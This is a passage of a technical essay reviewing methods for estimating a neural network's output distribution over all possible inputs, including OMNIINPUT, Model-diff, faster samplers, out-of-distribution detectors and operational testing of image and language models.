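The sampler may not have explored the longer texts well. Liu and colleagues print five of them with a logit of 7, and all five have "dazzling" as the second word and "textual" as the third. Independent samples from a vocabulary of 30,000 would almost never agree like this unless the network's output depended heavily on those words in those positions. The five texts more likely come from one stretch of the same walk. If the rest of the sample is similar, 200 texts per bin provide much less evidence than 200 independent ones would. The printed 10-token texts do not share words in this way.

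### From all inputs to likely inputs

A 2024 revision of *OMNIINPUT* extends the work to GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are general language models trained to predict the next token. Such a model has no single logit for a whole text, so Liu and colleagues used the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\text{NLL}(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. A low NLL means the text is predictable to the model.

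The table compares the texts that Liu and colleagues inspected. The number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length.

| Model | Tokens per text | Possible texts | Bins | Texts per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | about $10^{296}$ | 15 | about 200 |
| GPT-2 small | 25 | about $10^{118}$ | 30 | 30 to 300 |
| GPT-2 small | 100 | about $10^{470}$ | 10 | 280 to 860 |
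| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 25 | about $10^{113}$ | 10 | 73 to 370 |

All these input spaces are far smaller than the space of $10^{1888}$ possible images in the MNIST format. Each step took more compute with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the walk had a smaller space to cover. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{470{,}000}$ possible prompts of 100,000 tokens, a length many current models accept.

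The researchers also stopped trying to cover every input because, as *Model-diff* explains, most token sequences are random and examining them is of little use. *Model-diff* keeps only sequences whose NLL falls within a chosen low range, which was 2 to 4 in one experiment.

Keeping only texts with an NLL of 4 or less per token removes nearly the whole input space. A 25-token text within this limit has a probability of at least $e^{-4\times25}=e^{-100}$. The probabilities of all 25-token texts add up to one, so at most about $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$, of them can be within the limit. That is less than one in $10^{70}$ of the possible texts.

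The exact range matters too. If the number of texts grows at the same rate as this limit, raising the upper end from 4 to 4.1 lets in about 12 times as many 25-token texts and 22,000 times as many 100-token texts. Nearly all the texts in the range then lie close to its upper end, so where that end is set largely determines which texts the results describe.

Among 25-token GPT-2 texts, those with an NLL near 1.5 mostly repeated a phrase, such as "grocery stores". Those near 3.5 included readable passages, such as what looked like a company's address, and those near 5.5 were much harder to understand. The longer GPT-2 texts and those from Llama 2 were also repetitive at low NLL and confusing at high NLL.

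The repetition is not necessarily a mistake by the model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, although that sequence is very unlikely to occur. Similarly, one repetitive text can be more probable than any particular sensible sentence, while sensible sentences are more probable as a group because there are many more of them.

The narrower input space makes readable texts easier to find, but it cannot show how a model handles text to which it assigns low probability. Unfamiliar inputs often have low probability. The space also depends on the model under test, so two models get different tests. The 2025 journal version by Liu and colleagues adds OLMo, an openly published language model, but the abstract gives no figures for OLMo.

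### Comparing two language models

*Model-diff*, published in December 2024, deals with the problem of different tests by running each model on the other's texts. The procedure for models A and B is:

1. Use parallel tempering to sample texts from A's chosen NLL range, then correct the sample so that every text in the range counts equally.
2. Run B on these texts and record the difference $\mathcal D=\text{NLL}_A-\text{NLL}_B$ for each one.
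3. Do the same with texts sampled from B's range.
4. Put both sets of counts on the same scale and compare them.

The last step is necessary because sampling gives the share of texts with each difference but not the number of texts in either range. The texts that both models place in the range provide a common unit. If $s_A$ is the share of A's texts that B also places in the range, and $s_B$ is the reverse, then

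$$n_A s_A=n_B s_B$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the total numbers of texts in the two ranges. In an example from the paper, 80 of 100 texts from A and 200 of 300 texts from B are in the common set. The ratio $n_A/n_B$ is therefore $(200/300)/(80/100)$, or 5 to 6. This becomes unreliable when the two ranges have little in common, because few samples then fall in the common set.

To check the method, the researchers trained two small GPT-2-style models on sequences of eight digits whose sum is a multiple of 30. There are only $10^8$ eight-digit sequences, so they could run both models on all of them. The table divides the texts by which model they came from and whether the other model gave them a higher or lower NLL. All numbers are relative to the first column.

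| Models A and B | A's texts, higher NLL from B | A's texts, lower NLL from B | B's texts, lower NLL from A | B's texts, higher NLL from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit models, full count | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Digit models, sampled | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 tokens | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama and Llama 2, 25 tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

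The sampled and full counts for the digit models agree closely, but this is an easy test, like the earlier check on 5 by 5 images. About 3.8 million sequences, or 3.8% of the total, satisfy the rule, so uniform sampling would have found plenty of them. For the real models, uniform sampling would find almost none of the texts in the chosen range.

In every comparison of real models, each model gave a higher NLL to nearly all the texts sampled from the other. This can happen even if the models give similar NLLs to ordinary language. Texts with a high NLL vastly outnumber those with a low one, so many of the texts sampled from model A fall in the chosen NLL range only because of some quirk of A. Model B does not share the quirk and usually gives them a higher NLL.

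GPT-2 medium placed about 30 times as many 100-token texts in the range as GPT-2 small did. This difference is small per token, since $\ln 30$ is 3.4, or 0.034 per token. If counts grow in step with the limit above, moving the upper end of the range by 0.034 would have about the same effect.

The researchers also rated 25-token texts from each GPT-2 model, choosing texts with an NLL 0.6 to 1 higher under the other model. Precision was 0.56 for the small model's texts and 0.58 for the medium model's, and relative recall was 0.32 and 0.57. The paper concludes that the medium model is better, but the precision scores are nearly equal. The medium model's recall is higher mainly because about 1.7 times as many of its texts had an NLL difference in that range.

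Another experiment tested whether the method could recognize a copied model. The researchers added a little random noise to the weights of GPT-2 small. The noisy copy gave the original's texts higher NLLs than the original did, as expected, but the original gave almost all the copy's texts lower NLLs than the copy did. No pair of separately trained models in the table showed this pattern, so it could help identify copies. However, someone with both sets of weights could detect such a small change by comparing them directly. A harder and more useful test would use a copy that had been retrained or deliberately disguised.

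*Model-diff* uses a language model to score how plausible a text is, not to answer questions. Two models could assign similar NLLs to a set of prompts and still answer them differently, so these experiments do not show which prompts a model answers correctly.

### Faster samplers

One way to speed up a walk is to change many values per step. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and Liu introduced the discrete Langevin proposal, which Liu and colleagues adapted for *OMNIINPUT*. It computes the gradient once, then draws a new value for every pixel separately, with probability

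$$q(x_i'\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\frac12\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x_i'-x_i)-\frac{(x_i'-x_i)^2}{2\alpha}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the logarithm of the weight that the walk should give each input. The first term favours changes that raise $g$, and the second discourages large changes. The step size $\alpha$ controls how much the image changes. If each pixel of an MNIST image changes with a probability of 5%, about 39 pixels change per gradient, compared with one under GWL.

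The gradient describes $g$ accurately only near the current image, so the walk rejects most proposals if they change too much at once. Sun, Dai and Schuurmans showed in 2022 that, for simple problems with $N$ values, well-tuned proposals of this general kind are more efficient than random ones by a factor that grows as $N^{2/3}$, so the required number of steps grows roughly as $N^{1/3}$ instead of $N$. A deep network may not be simple enough for this result to apply.

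Ram and Ram list several later refinements. Some samplers alternate between large steps that explore and small steps that refine, and a 2025 method raises the temperature again when a walk stalls. Ram and Ram note that such methods still depend on the gradient at the current input. Another option is to train a separate diffusion model to generate inputs with high scores, but this takes extra computation. Counting inputs would also require correcting for how often the diffusion model generates each one.

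Their own method uses copies of the network saved during training. They start the walk on an early copy and move to later ones until it reaches the finished network. This can help even when the finished network responds only to one exact pattern. Suppose the pattern involves ten pixels, and let $y_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ matches it and −1 if not. The score can be written as

$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1+y_i}{2}=\frac{1}{1024}\Big(1+\sum_i y_i+\sum_{i<j}y_iy_j+\dots\Big)$$

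Many networks first learn the terms that involve few pixels. The table compares the score of a network that has learned only the single-pixel and two-pixel terms with the score of the finished network. Both scores are multiplied by 1,024, and the early score omits the constant.

| Matching pixels | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early network | −5 | −1 | 7 | 19 | 35 | 55 |
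| Finished network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |

The finished network's output doesn't change until all ten pixels match, whereas the early network's output rises with each additional match. Ram and Ram tested such a pattern with 500 irrelevant variables added. Their method found it in 99% of 40-step runs. Gibbs-with-Gradients, applied only to the finished network, found it in 12% of 2,000-step runs.

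The method also helped with networks trained on real data. For a model of black and white MNIST digits, samples after 10,000 steps had an FID of 5.5 (lower is better), compared with 21.1 for the usual method of gradually lowering the temperature. Ram and Ram also searched for DNA sequences that a convolutional network predicted would bind strongly to a protein. After 60 steps, the median predicted strength on a logarithmic scale was 10.0 with their method, 2.7 with Gibbs-with-Gradients and −0.8 with parallel tempering.

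These experiments measure how well the method finds high-scoring inputs but do not estimate how many such inputs exist. The method also needs the saved copies, which developers do not always keep or publish. Most seriously for current models, it does not apply to transformers. In Ram and Ram's tests, transformers could learn a two-variable term before learning all the single-variable ones, so their early copies do not form the same orderly series. The method could still be worth trying on ResNet-18, since Ram and Ram found the expected order of learning in networks of that type.

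### From 784 pixels to 150,528 values

In 2023, Liu and colleagues left ImageNet for future work. There seems to be no published estimate of the output distribution over all possible inputs for an ImageNet-scale network, a vision transformer or a classifier that matches images with text. Someone may have produced one, but its absence would be unsurprising given the arithmetic.

ImageNet classifiers commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

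| Quantity | MNIST image | ImageNet image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 150,528 | 192 |
| Possible images | $10^{1888}$ | $10^{362{,}507}$ | |
| Log count of the whole input space | 4,347 | 834,704 | 192 |
| Possible changes of one value | 199,920 | 38,384,640 | 192 |
| Pixel positions | 784 | 50,176 | 64 |

A walk that changes one value at a time would need about 192 times as many steps to cover the same share of an image. With 64 times as many positions, each step would take the same convolutional network about 64 times as much computation. Together, these factors would turn one day of sampling into about 34 years. If proposals that change many values at once let the number of steps grow only as $N^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of values, the factor of 192 falls to about 6 and one day becomes about one year. The real increase could be smaller, because a tiny network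 leaves much of a modern graphics card idle. Estimating the distribution separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would multiply the time by up to 1,000.

These estimates assume that the barriers get no worse. That is doubtful, because the sampler already struggled with ResNet-18 on 784-pixel images. Solving the problem of input size would therefore not be enough, and there is no simple way to calculate how long a walk would stay stuck in a larger network.

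Accuracy is also harder to achieve. Wang and Landau's log counts for a small magnet were off by 0.035% on average. An error of 0.035% of the full range of log counts would make a count wrong by a factor of about 5 for MNIST-sized images and by a factor of $10^{127}$ for ImageNet-sized images. At the larger size, precision estimates might still be usable, since precision depends mainly on the most populous bin above the threshold, but comparisons of recall would be meaningless.

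Uniform sampling remains practical at this size. One graphics card can easily run an ImageNet classifier on a million random images. The results would show which labels and confidence levels are most common across the input space, but would miss any outputs the network gives only to images resembling photographs.

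## Must the full input-output map be known before deployment?

In the study that introduced GWL, Liu and colleagues call it "crucial to obtain the complete output distribution" of a network used in an open world. Their argument, which *OMNIINPUT* develops further, runs as follows:

1. A deployed model can receive any input of the right format.
2. Its failures on inputs outside the test sets matter.
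3. Without prior knowledge of what will arrive, every input counts equally.
4. Developers should therefore study the model's behaviour over the whole input space.

They present the results as a way to help decide a model's limits in real use, and do not demand that developers delay deployment until the map is complete.

### Can any input arrive, and does it matter?

Whether a model can receive any possible input depends on how inputs reach it. A website that accepts uploads can receive any image, and people can type almost anything into a chatbot. A digit reader attached to a scanner receives only what the scanner produces. Scans can be smudged, crooked or upside down, but their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar shades, so an image of independent random pixels will practically never occur.

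*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives good evidence that failures outside the test set matter. It describes a classifier that identified small stream animals, mostly insects, so that biologists could judge water quality. Dietterich's team trained it on 54 kinds, and it was about 90% accurate. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and stream samples also contain leaves and trash. Unfamiliar inputs would have been routine, and Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until the team dealt with them.

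Those inputs were leaves and insects, though, not static. The harm also depends on how the classifier's answer is used. If a digit reader calls static a 0 and nobody acts on the answer, the error does little harm.

### Does ignorance justify equal weights?

The claim that every input counts equally is the weakest step in the argument. Developers usually know a lot about which inputs a classifier will receive, as the scanner example shows. Even if they knew nothing, there would be more than one way to weight inputs equally.

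Most image files do not store the amount of light directly. They store roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2, which reserves more of the available shades for dark tones. If all stored values are equally likely, a pixel has a 73% chance of emitting less than half the maximum light. If files stored the light directly, the chance would be 50%. For a 784-pixel image, the chance that every pixel falls in this darker half differs between the two formats by a factor of

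$$\left(\frac{0.73}{0.50}\right)^{784}\approx 10^{129}$$

Both formats give every input equal weight, yet they disagree enormously about how common dark images are.

Physicists face the same choice, but they can check theirs against experiments, which match the predictions made by giving equal weight to every configuration of an isolated system. No comparable process moves a deployed classifier's inputs through all possible pixel values.

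### What the uniform measure leaves out

Nearly all inputs sampled uniformly from the input space are noise that no camera produces, so the failure rate on them gives almost no information about risk in use.

Suppose recognizable images make up a share $v$ of the input space. Take two digit readers that give the same answers on everything else, and let one be right on every recognizable image and the other wrong on every one. Their failure rates under the uniform measure, $U_A$ and $U_B$, satisfy

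$$|U_A-U_B|= v$$

If $v$ is $10^{-1000}$, no sample could reveal the difference between a reader that is perfect in a post office and one that is useless there. Conversely, two readers that agree on every recognizable image can have uniform failure rates near 0% and near 100%, depending only on how they respond to static.

Average performance is not much help against attackers either. An attacker needs only one input that works and a way to find it, so the worst case matters, and search is the natural way to explore it.

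*OMNIINPUT* avoids part of this problem because it measures precision only over inputs whose logit is above a chosen threshold. But it counts each of those inputs equally, so noisy images can still dominate the set.

The 2025 version describes the input space as "internet-scale data", which sounds closer to an operational distribution. In their 2024 revision, Liu and colleagues considered drawing inputs directly from the internet but judged it impractical because a model would be confident about few of them. Their language-model experiments still use a uniform measure, but over a narrower range of texts.

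### Two replies to the objection

People can supply strange inputs on purpose. *Better the Devil you Know* tested attacks that start from images outside the training distribution and alter them slightly until a classifier gives a label chosen by the attacker. In its CIFAR-10 illustration, average confidence on these unfamiliar images was 53% before they were altered and 100% after. The attacks also worked on a commercial content-moderation service and on physical traffic signs. Against networks trained to resist adversarial examples, attacks that started from unfamiliar images succeeded up to four times as often as those that started from familiar ones.

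This is a strong reason to test outside the training distribution, but the attackers found their inputs by search and did not need to know how many such inputs exist. The count matters more for an attacker who cannot run a search and uploads static instead. If most static gets the same confident label, one attempt is enough. A developer can check for this with uniform sampling, without GWL.

The other reply is that the samples reveal which features a model relies on, such as the black backgrounds for the digit networks and the positive words for the sentiment classifier. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small repeatedly produced email addresses before a particular friendly greeting. They also found what looked like company names with addresses, and said this might be a privacy leak. When they looked these up, the names and addresses did not seem to match, so the model seems more likely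 to have invented them than to have leaked real records. Still, few testers would have thought to include such texts in a test set.

These discoveries come from looking at samples, so they do not require a complete or even accurate count. They are only leads, because samples that are mostly noise may not reveal a feature that matters for real photographs.

Liu and colleagues also defend judging each model by inputs it selects itself. They imagine two models that search a vast number of sentences for fluent ones. The first returns repeated words, and the second returns three fluent sentences and two garbled ones. A judge can reasonably prefer the second model even though the two lists differ. This argument is convincing for a model whose job is to search, such as a filter that scans the web, but less so for a digit reader attached to a scanner, which never has to pick digits out of all possible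 images.

### Why a histogram is not the map

In one sense, anyone with a network's weights already has the full input-output map, because they can compute the output for any input. But they lack a way to survey those outputs and compare them with human judgement. The output distribution summarizes how many inputs get each output, but doesn't identify those inputs.

Even in the four-pixel example, where the counts for outputs 0 to 4 were 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, the number of different maps with exactly this histogram is

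$$\frac{16!}{1!\,4!\,6!\,4!\,1!}=50{,}450{,}400$$

The missing information can include everything that makes a classifier useful. Take a good digit network $f$ and build a new one that scrambles the pixels in a fixed way before passing them on:

$$f'(x)=f(s(x))$$

The scrambling $s$ maps the set of possible images one-to-one onto itself, so $f'$ has exactly the same output distribution as $f$. On real digits, however, $f'$ would probably do little better than guessing. People who saw its representative inputs might notice the problem, because any digits among them would be scrambled. *OMNIINPUT* therefore needs human ratings as well as counts.

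A histogram also leaves out where inputs lie relative to each other. Vrabel found in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that paths through the input space generally connect different images with similar predictions, and that these paths are almost straight in trained networks. The histogram would be the same if those images lay in thousands of separate clusters. It also doesn't show how far a real digit is from the nearest input that the network misclassifies.

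### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer who could reliably reject unfamiliar inputs would not need to know how the classifier labels them. OOD detectors try to reject these inputs by computing a score $g(x)$ for each input and passing only those that score above a threshold $\tau$ to the classifier. Open-set recognition methods try to reject inputs from new classes.

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested six detectors with CIFAR-10 classifiers. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many of 1,000 unfamiliar images also passed. The table shows four of the detectors:

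- ODIN uses an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal signals are from those typical of each class.
- The autoencoder detector rejects images that an autoencoder cannot rebuild well.
- Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images.

The altered images had changes of up to eight shades per value, chosen by an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector.

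| Detector | Internet photos that pass | Altered photos that pass | Static that passes | Altered static that passes | Static that passes with another classifier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 30.3% | 100.0% | 12.1% | 73.1% | 53.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.5% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Autoencoder | 93.6% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 24.6% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 85.7% |

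The autoencoder row illustrates the objection to the uniform measure. None of the 1,000 static images passed the detector, so by the rule of three, the true share of static images that would pass is probably below 0.3%. A classifier behind this detector would therefore score very well under the uniform measure, yet it would label nearly all the internet photographs, none of which showed an object from its ten classes.

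Detectors do not always reject static, however. Outlier Exposure rejected all of it with one classifier design but accepted most of it with another. ODIN accepted all the static when the classifier was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of more varied photographs.

Attackers got almost every altered photograph past these four detectors. The 2019 experiments in *Better the Devil you Know* had similar results. Detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images but missed up to 99.8% of altered ones. Training the classifier on adversarial examples helped against altered images but could make other inputs harder to detect. With the ODIN detector, the share of altered internet photos that passed and got the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to 29.3%, but the share of ordinary static that passed rose from 12.1% to 100%.

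More recent comparisons without an attacker still find no detector that works best everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude from their 2026 tests that a detector's success depends largely on the features the classifier has learned. On strongly shifted images, the scores that stayed competitive for vision transformers differed from those that did best for convolutional networks. They also describe a 2025 benchmark in which Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that methods suited to everyday photographs often failed on the medical data. A developer therefore has to test a detector with the classifier and the kind of images it will be used with.

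Dietterich attributes the difficulty of detecting new classes to the features a classifier learns, which separate its known classes. A new object usually activates fewer of these features, so the detector responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. He and a colleague tested this by blurring the objects in photographs and measuring which internal features changed. Most of the detector's score came from features that the object itself had activated. By this account, the detector would accept an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant but could reject a familiar object that is partly hidden. In the studies he reviews, a detector based on the largest logit ranked a familiar image above a new one 73% to 91% of the time.

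Even a modest error rate can make the results unreliable when unfamiliar inputs are common. For the insect classifier, Dietterich's team estimated in 2011 that a detector would reject 20% of known insects if it accepted 20% of unknown ones. Suppose half of 100 specimens are unknown. The detector would accept 40 known and 10 unknown insects, and a classifier with 90% accuracy on the known ones would correctly label only 36 of the 50 accepted insects.

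Detectors are mainly meant to catch confident labels on inputs that belong to none of the known classes, but they can also catch some wrong labels on valid inputs. Averly and Chao argue in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that a detector should accept an input exactly when the classifier labels it correctly. A 1 written in chalk should pass if the classifier labels it a 1, however unfamiliar it looks. In their tests with ImageNet classifiers, the detectors that were best at catching new classes were not the best at catching wrong labels on known classes. Using the classifier's highest probability often worked better than newer methods for catching those wrong labels.

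Detectors offer little protection when an input's meaning changes but the network's label for it does not. If someone turns a 3 into a clear 5, a detector should accept the result because it is an ordinary digit. If the change leaves the network's internal signals the same, as in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, any detector that uses only those signals must give both images the same score.

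### Estimating accuracy on operational data

A developer can measure how often the classifier fails on the inputs it actually receives, instead of guarding against every possible input. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight ways of choosing which inputs people should label. They chose between 50 and 800 images from a large unlabelled collection that represented the data a classifier receives in use.

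Labeling 200 randomly chosen inputs estimates the accuracy of a 90% accurate classifier with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. But such a sample contains few failures for developers to learn from. On the MNIST networks, it contained an average of 14.6.

Another method chooses uncertain predictions more often. If $C_i$ is the classifier's confidence on image $i$, the chance of drawing that image is

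$$\pi_i=\frac{1-C_i}{\sum_j(1-C_j)}$$

With $n$ draws from $N$ images, and $z_i$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Importance sampling can be applied to a fixed collection of images. With 200 labels, it found 69.8 failures on average for the MNIST networks, almost five times as many as random selection found. Its accuracy estimates were about as good as those from random selection on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-100.

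The method handles confident errors poorly. Suppose the average of $1-C_i$ is 5% and the tester labels 200 images. A failure with 80% confidence adds 0.125 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, but one with 99.99% confidence adds 250 points, which pushes the estimate above 100%. Most runs will miss such an image because it is very unlikely to be drawn. Guerriero and colleagues saw large jumps of this kind mostly in a variant that first grouped images by confidence. Random selection was the most stable method because it does not rely on the classifier's confidence.

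Operational testing is the most direct way to measure wrong labels on valid inputs. It can also count confident labels on meaningless inputs, if such inputs occur in the data and the labellers can answer "none of these". The *DeepSample* experiments did not test this, because every image belonged to a known class. Their "operational" images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the data distribution had not shifted. If an input's meaning changes but the classifier still gives it the old label, the test counts this as an ordinary wrong label, and only if that input is sampled.

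Small samples cannot rule out rare failures, and the result applies only to the period in which the developer collected the data.

### Monitoring after release

A deployed model soon processes more inputs than any tester could label. If it processes a million inputs a day, a failure that affects one in a million occurs about once a day. This failure is hard to notice because nobody checks most of the answers.

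Dietterich suggests watching for near misses as well as harm. A self-driving car might have a rule to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car may record no problem because it kept its distance. A better monitor would estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. For a classifier, a similar signal is a clerk's correction of a label before anyone acts on it.

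If the failure comes from a new class, developers can simply collect examples and retrain the classifier, but a new kind of hazard may require extra sensors or a different design. Dietterich draws on research into organizations that run dangerous systems safely. Their staff assume that unknown failures exist and treat anomalies as symptoms of a problem. He notes that people still do this work, although he thinks AI could help them.

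Monitoring can reveal all three kinds of failure, including changes of meaning that don't affect the output, but only where a person or another system checks the classifier's answers against the truth. An insect expert who checks a sample of labels will find failures that the classifier's confidence scores don't indicate. Monitoring finds failures only after they happen, so it suits systems whose early mistakes are minor and reversible, but it is a poor substitute for testing when one mistake can kill someone.

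### Would a perfect classifier also be a perfect generator?

Studying the whole map also raises the question of what a good one would look like. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues conjecture that a perfect classifier and a perfect generator could be the same model.

This is true if the classifier's score for a 1 measures how likely people are to write each image. Suppose the score is

$$z(x)=\ln p(x\mid 1)+\text{constant}$$

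In that case, a sampler that weights each image by $e^{z(x)}$ draws images of a 1 exactly as often as people write them. Conversely, a model of $p(x\mid 0)$ and $p(x\mid 1)$ can choose a label using Bayes' rule and treat an image as unfamiliar when both are tiny.

But a perfect classifier need not have such scores, so it may not be a perfect generator. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves every label unchanged but changes the images the sampler draws. And if the classifier gives all recognizable 1s the same high score, the sampler will mostly produce very noisy ones, as explained earlier.

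A model can generate text well and still be a poor judge of its inputs. Language models learn to generate text, but the texts they rate most probable are repetitive rather than readable. Liu and colleagues had two people rate texts with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) between 3.5 and 4.1. The average ratings were between 0.19 and 0.26 and did not improve as the texts became more likely. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at choosing the next token may not carry over to the likelihood it assigns to a whole sentence.

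Images can also be unlikely but still have a clear meaning. A 1 written in chalk may be extremely unlikely under a model of pen strokes, but people recognize it at once. A classifier that rejected every unlikely image would wrongly reject it.

Learning to generate may still help in practice. Among the four networks compared earlier, the ResNet trained to generate 1s had the best scores on most of the unfamiliar test sets. This result comes from one network and one digit, so it supports the conjecture only modestly.

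### Claiming only a small volume of the input space

*Open-Category Classification*, an essay on AI safety, proposes that a classifier should label most of the input space "unknown" and assign a known category only in a small, simple region around its training examples. An ordinary cat classifier divides the whole space into "cat" and "not cat", so both regions extend far beyond its training examples.

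The proposal adds a penalty for claimed volume to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda_1R(\theta)+\lambda_2\hat V(f)$$

$L$ penalizes wrong answers on the training data, $R$ penalizes complicated networks, and $\hat V$ grows with the share of the input space that the classifier assigns to a known class. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between these terms. Without $R$, the total would be lowest for a classifier that assigned known classes only within a contorted region containing just the training images. A reader of the essay considered multiplying the loss by the volume, but realized that a classifier could then reduce the product to zero by calling everything unknown. Adding the terms avoids this, as long as the volume penalty is not too strong.

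It is easy to calculate how much of the input space a decision tree assigns to each class, because the tree classifies inputs through a series of simple comparisons. If the input is one grey pixel and the tree answers "cat" for shades 200 to 255, it assigns 56 of the 256 possible inputs to that class. No such shortcut works for a large neural network, and random sampling shows only whether a class covers a substantial share of the space.

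The essay's preferred approximation compresses each image into a latent code and classifies the code. It searches inward from the edges of the latent space until the output changes from "unknown" to a known class, which traces the outer surface of the claimed region. The surface is a good guide to volume because high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the outside. In a 50-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost tenth of the radius contains $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%, of the volume.

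The computation required grows exponentially with the number of values in the code, although it is still far less than for pixels. More seriously, volume among codes need not match volume among images. The encoder also gives static a code, which may fall inside the region for a known class. As stated in the essay, the code space needs room for unfamiliar images to land elsewhere, but training the encoder on familiar images does not ensure that they will.

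Choosing the penalty is also difficult. Suppose a digit reader classifies $10^{1800}$ of the $10^{1888}$ possible images as digits. Their share of the space is $10^{-88}$, so penalizing the share directly would give a penalty of practically zero, even if nearly all of these images were meaningless. The essay therefore proposes using some function to convert the share into a usable penalty. The logarithm of the number of images classified as digits is a natural choice.

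Penalizing the log count would mostly discourage tolerance of noise, whereas recall over the input space mostly rewards it. A digit classifier for clean scans can safely reject noisy digits, but one for old, stained documents needs to recognize them. How much of the input space a classifier should accept depends on the operational distribution, which the uniform measure does not reflect.

The essay reports no experiments, but it suggests comparing an ordinary classifier with a volume-penalizing one in an input space small enough to list in full. The 5-by-5 digit grids would suit this well, because running both networks on all 34 million images would give the exact claimed volume for each.
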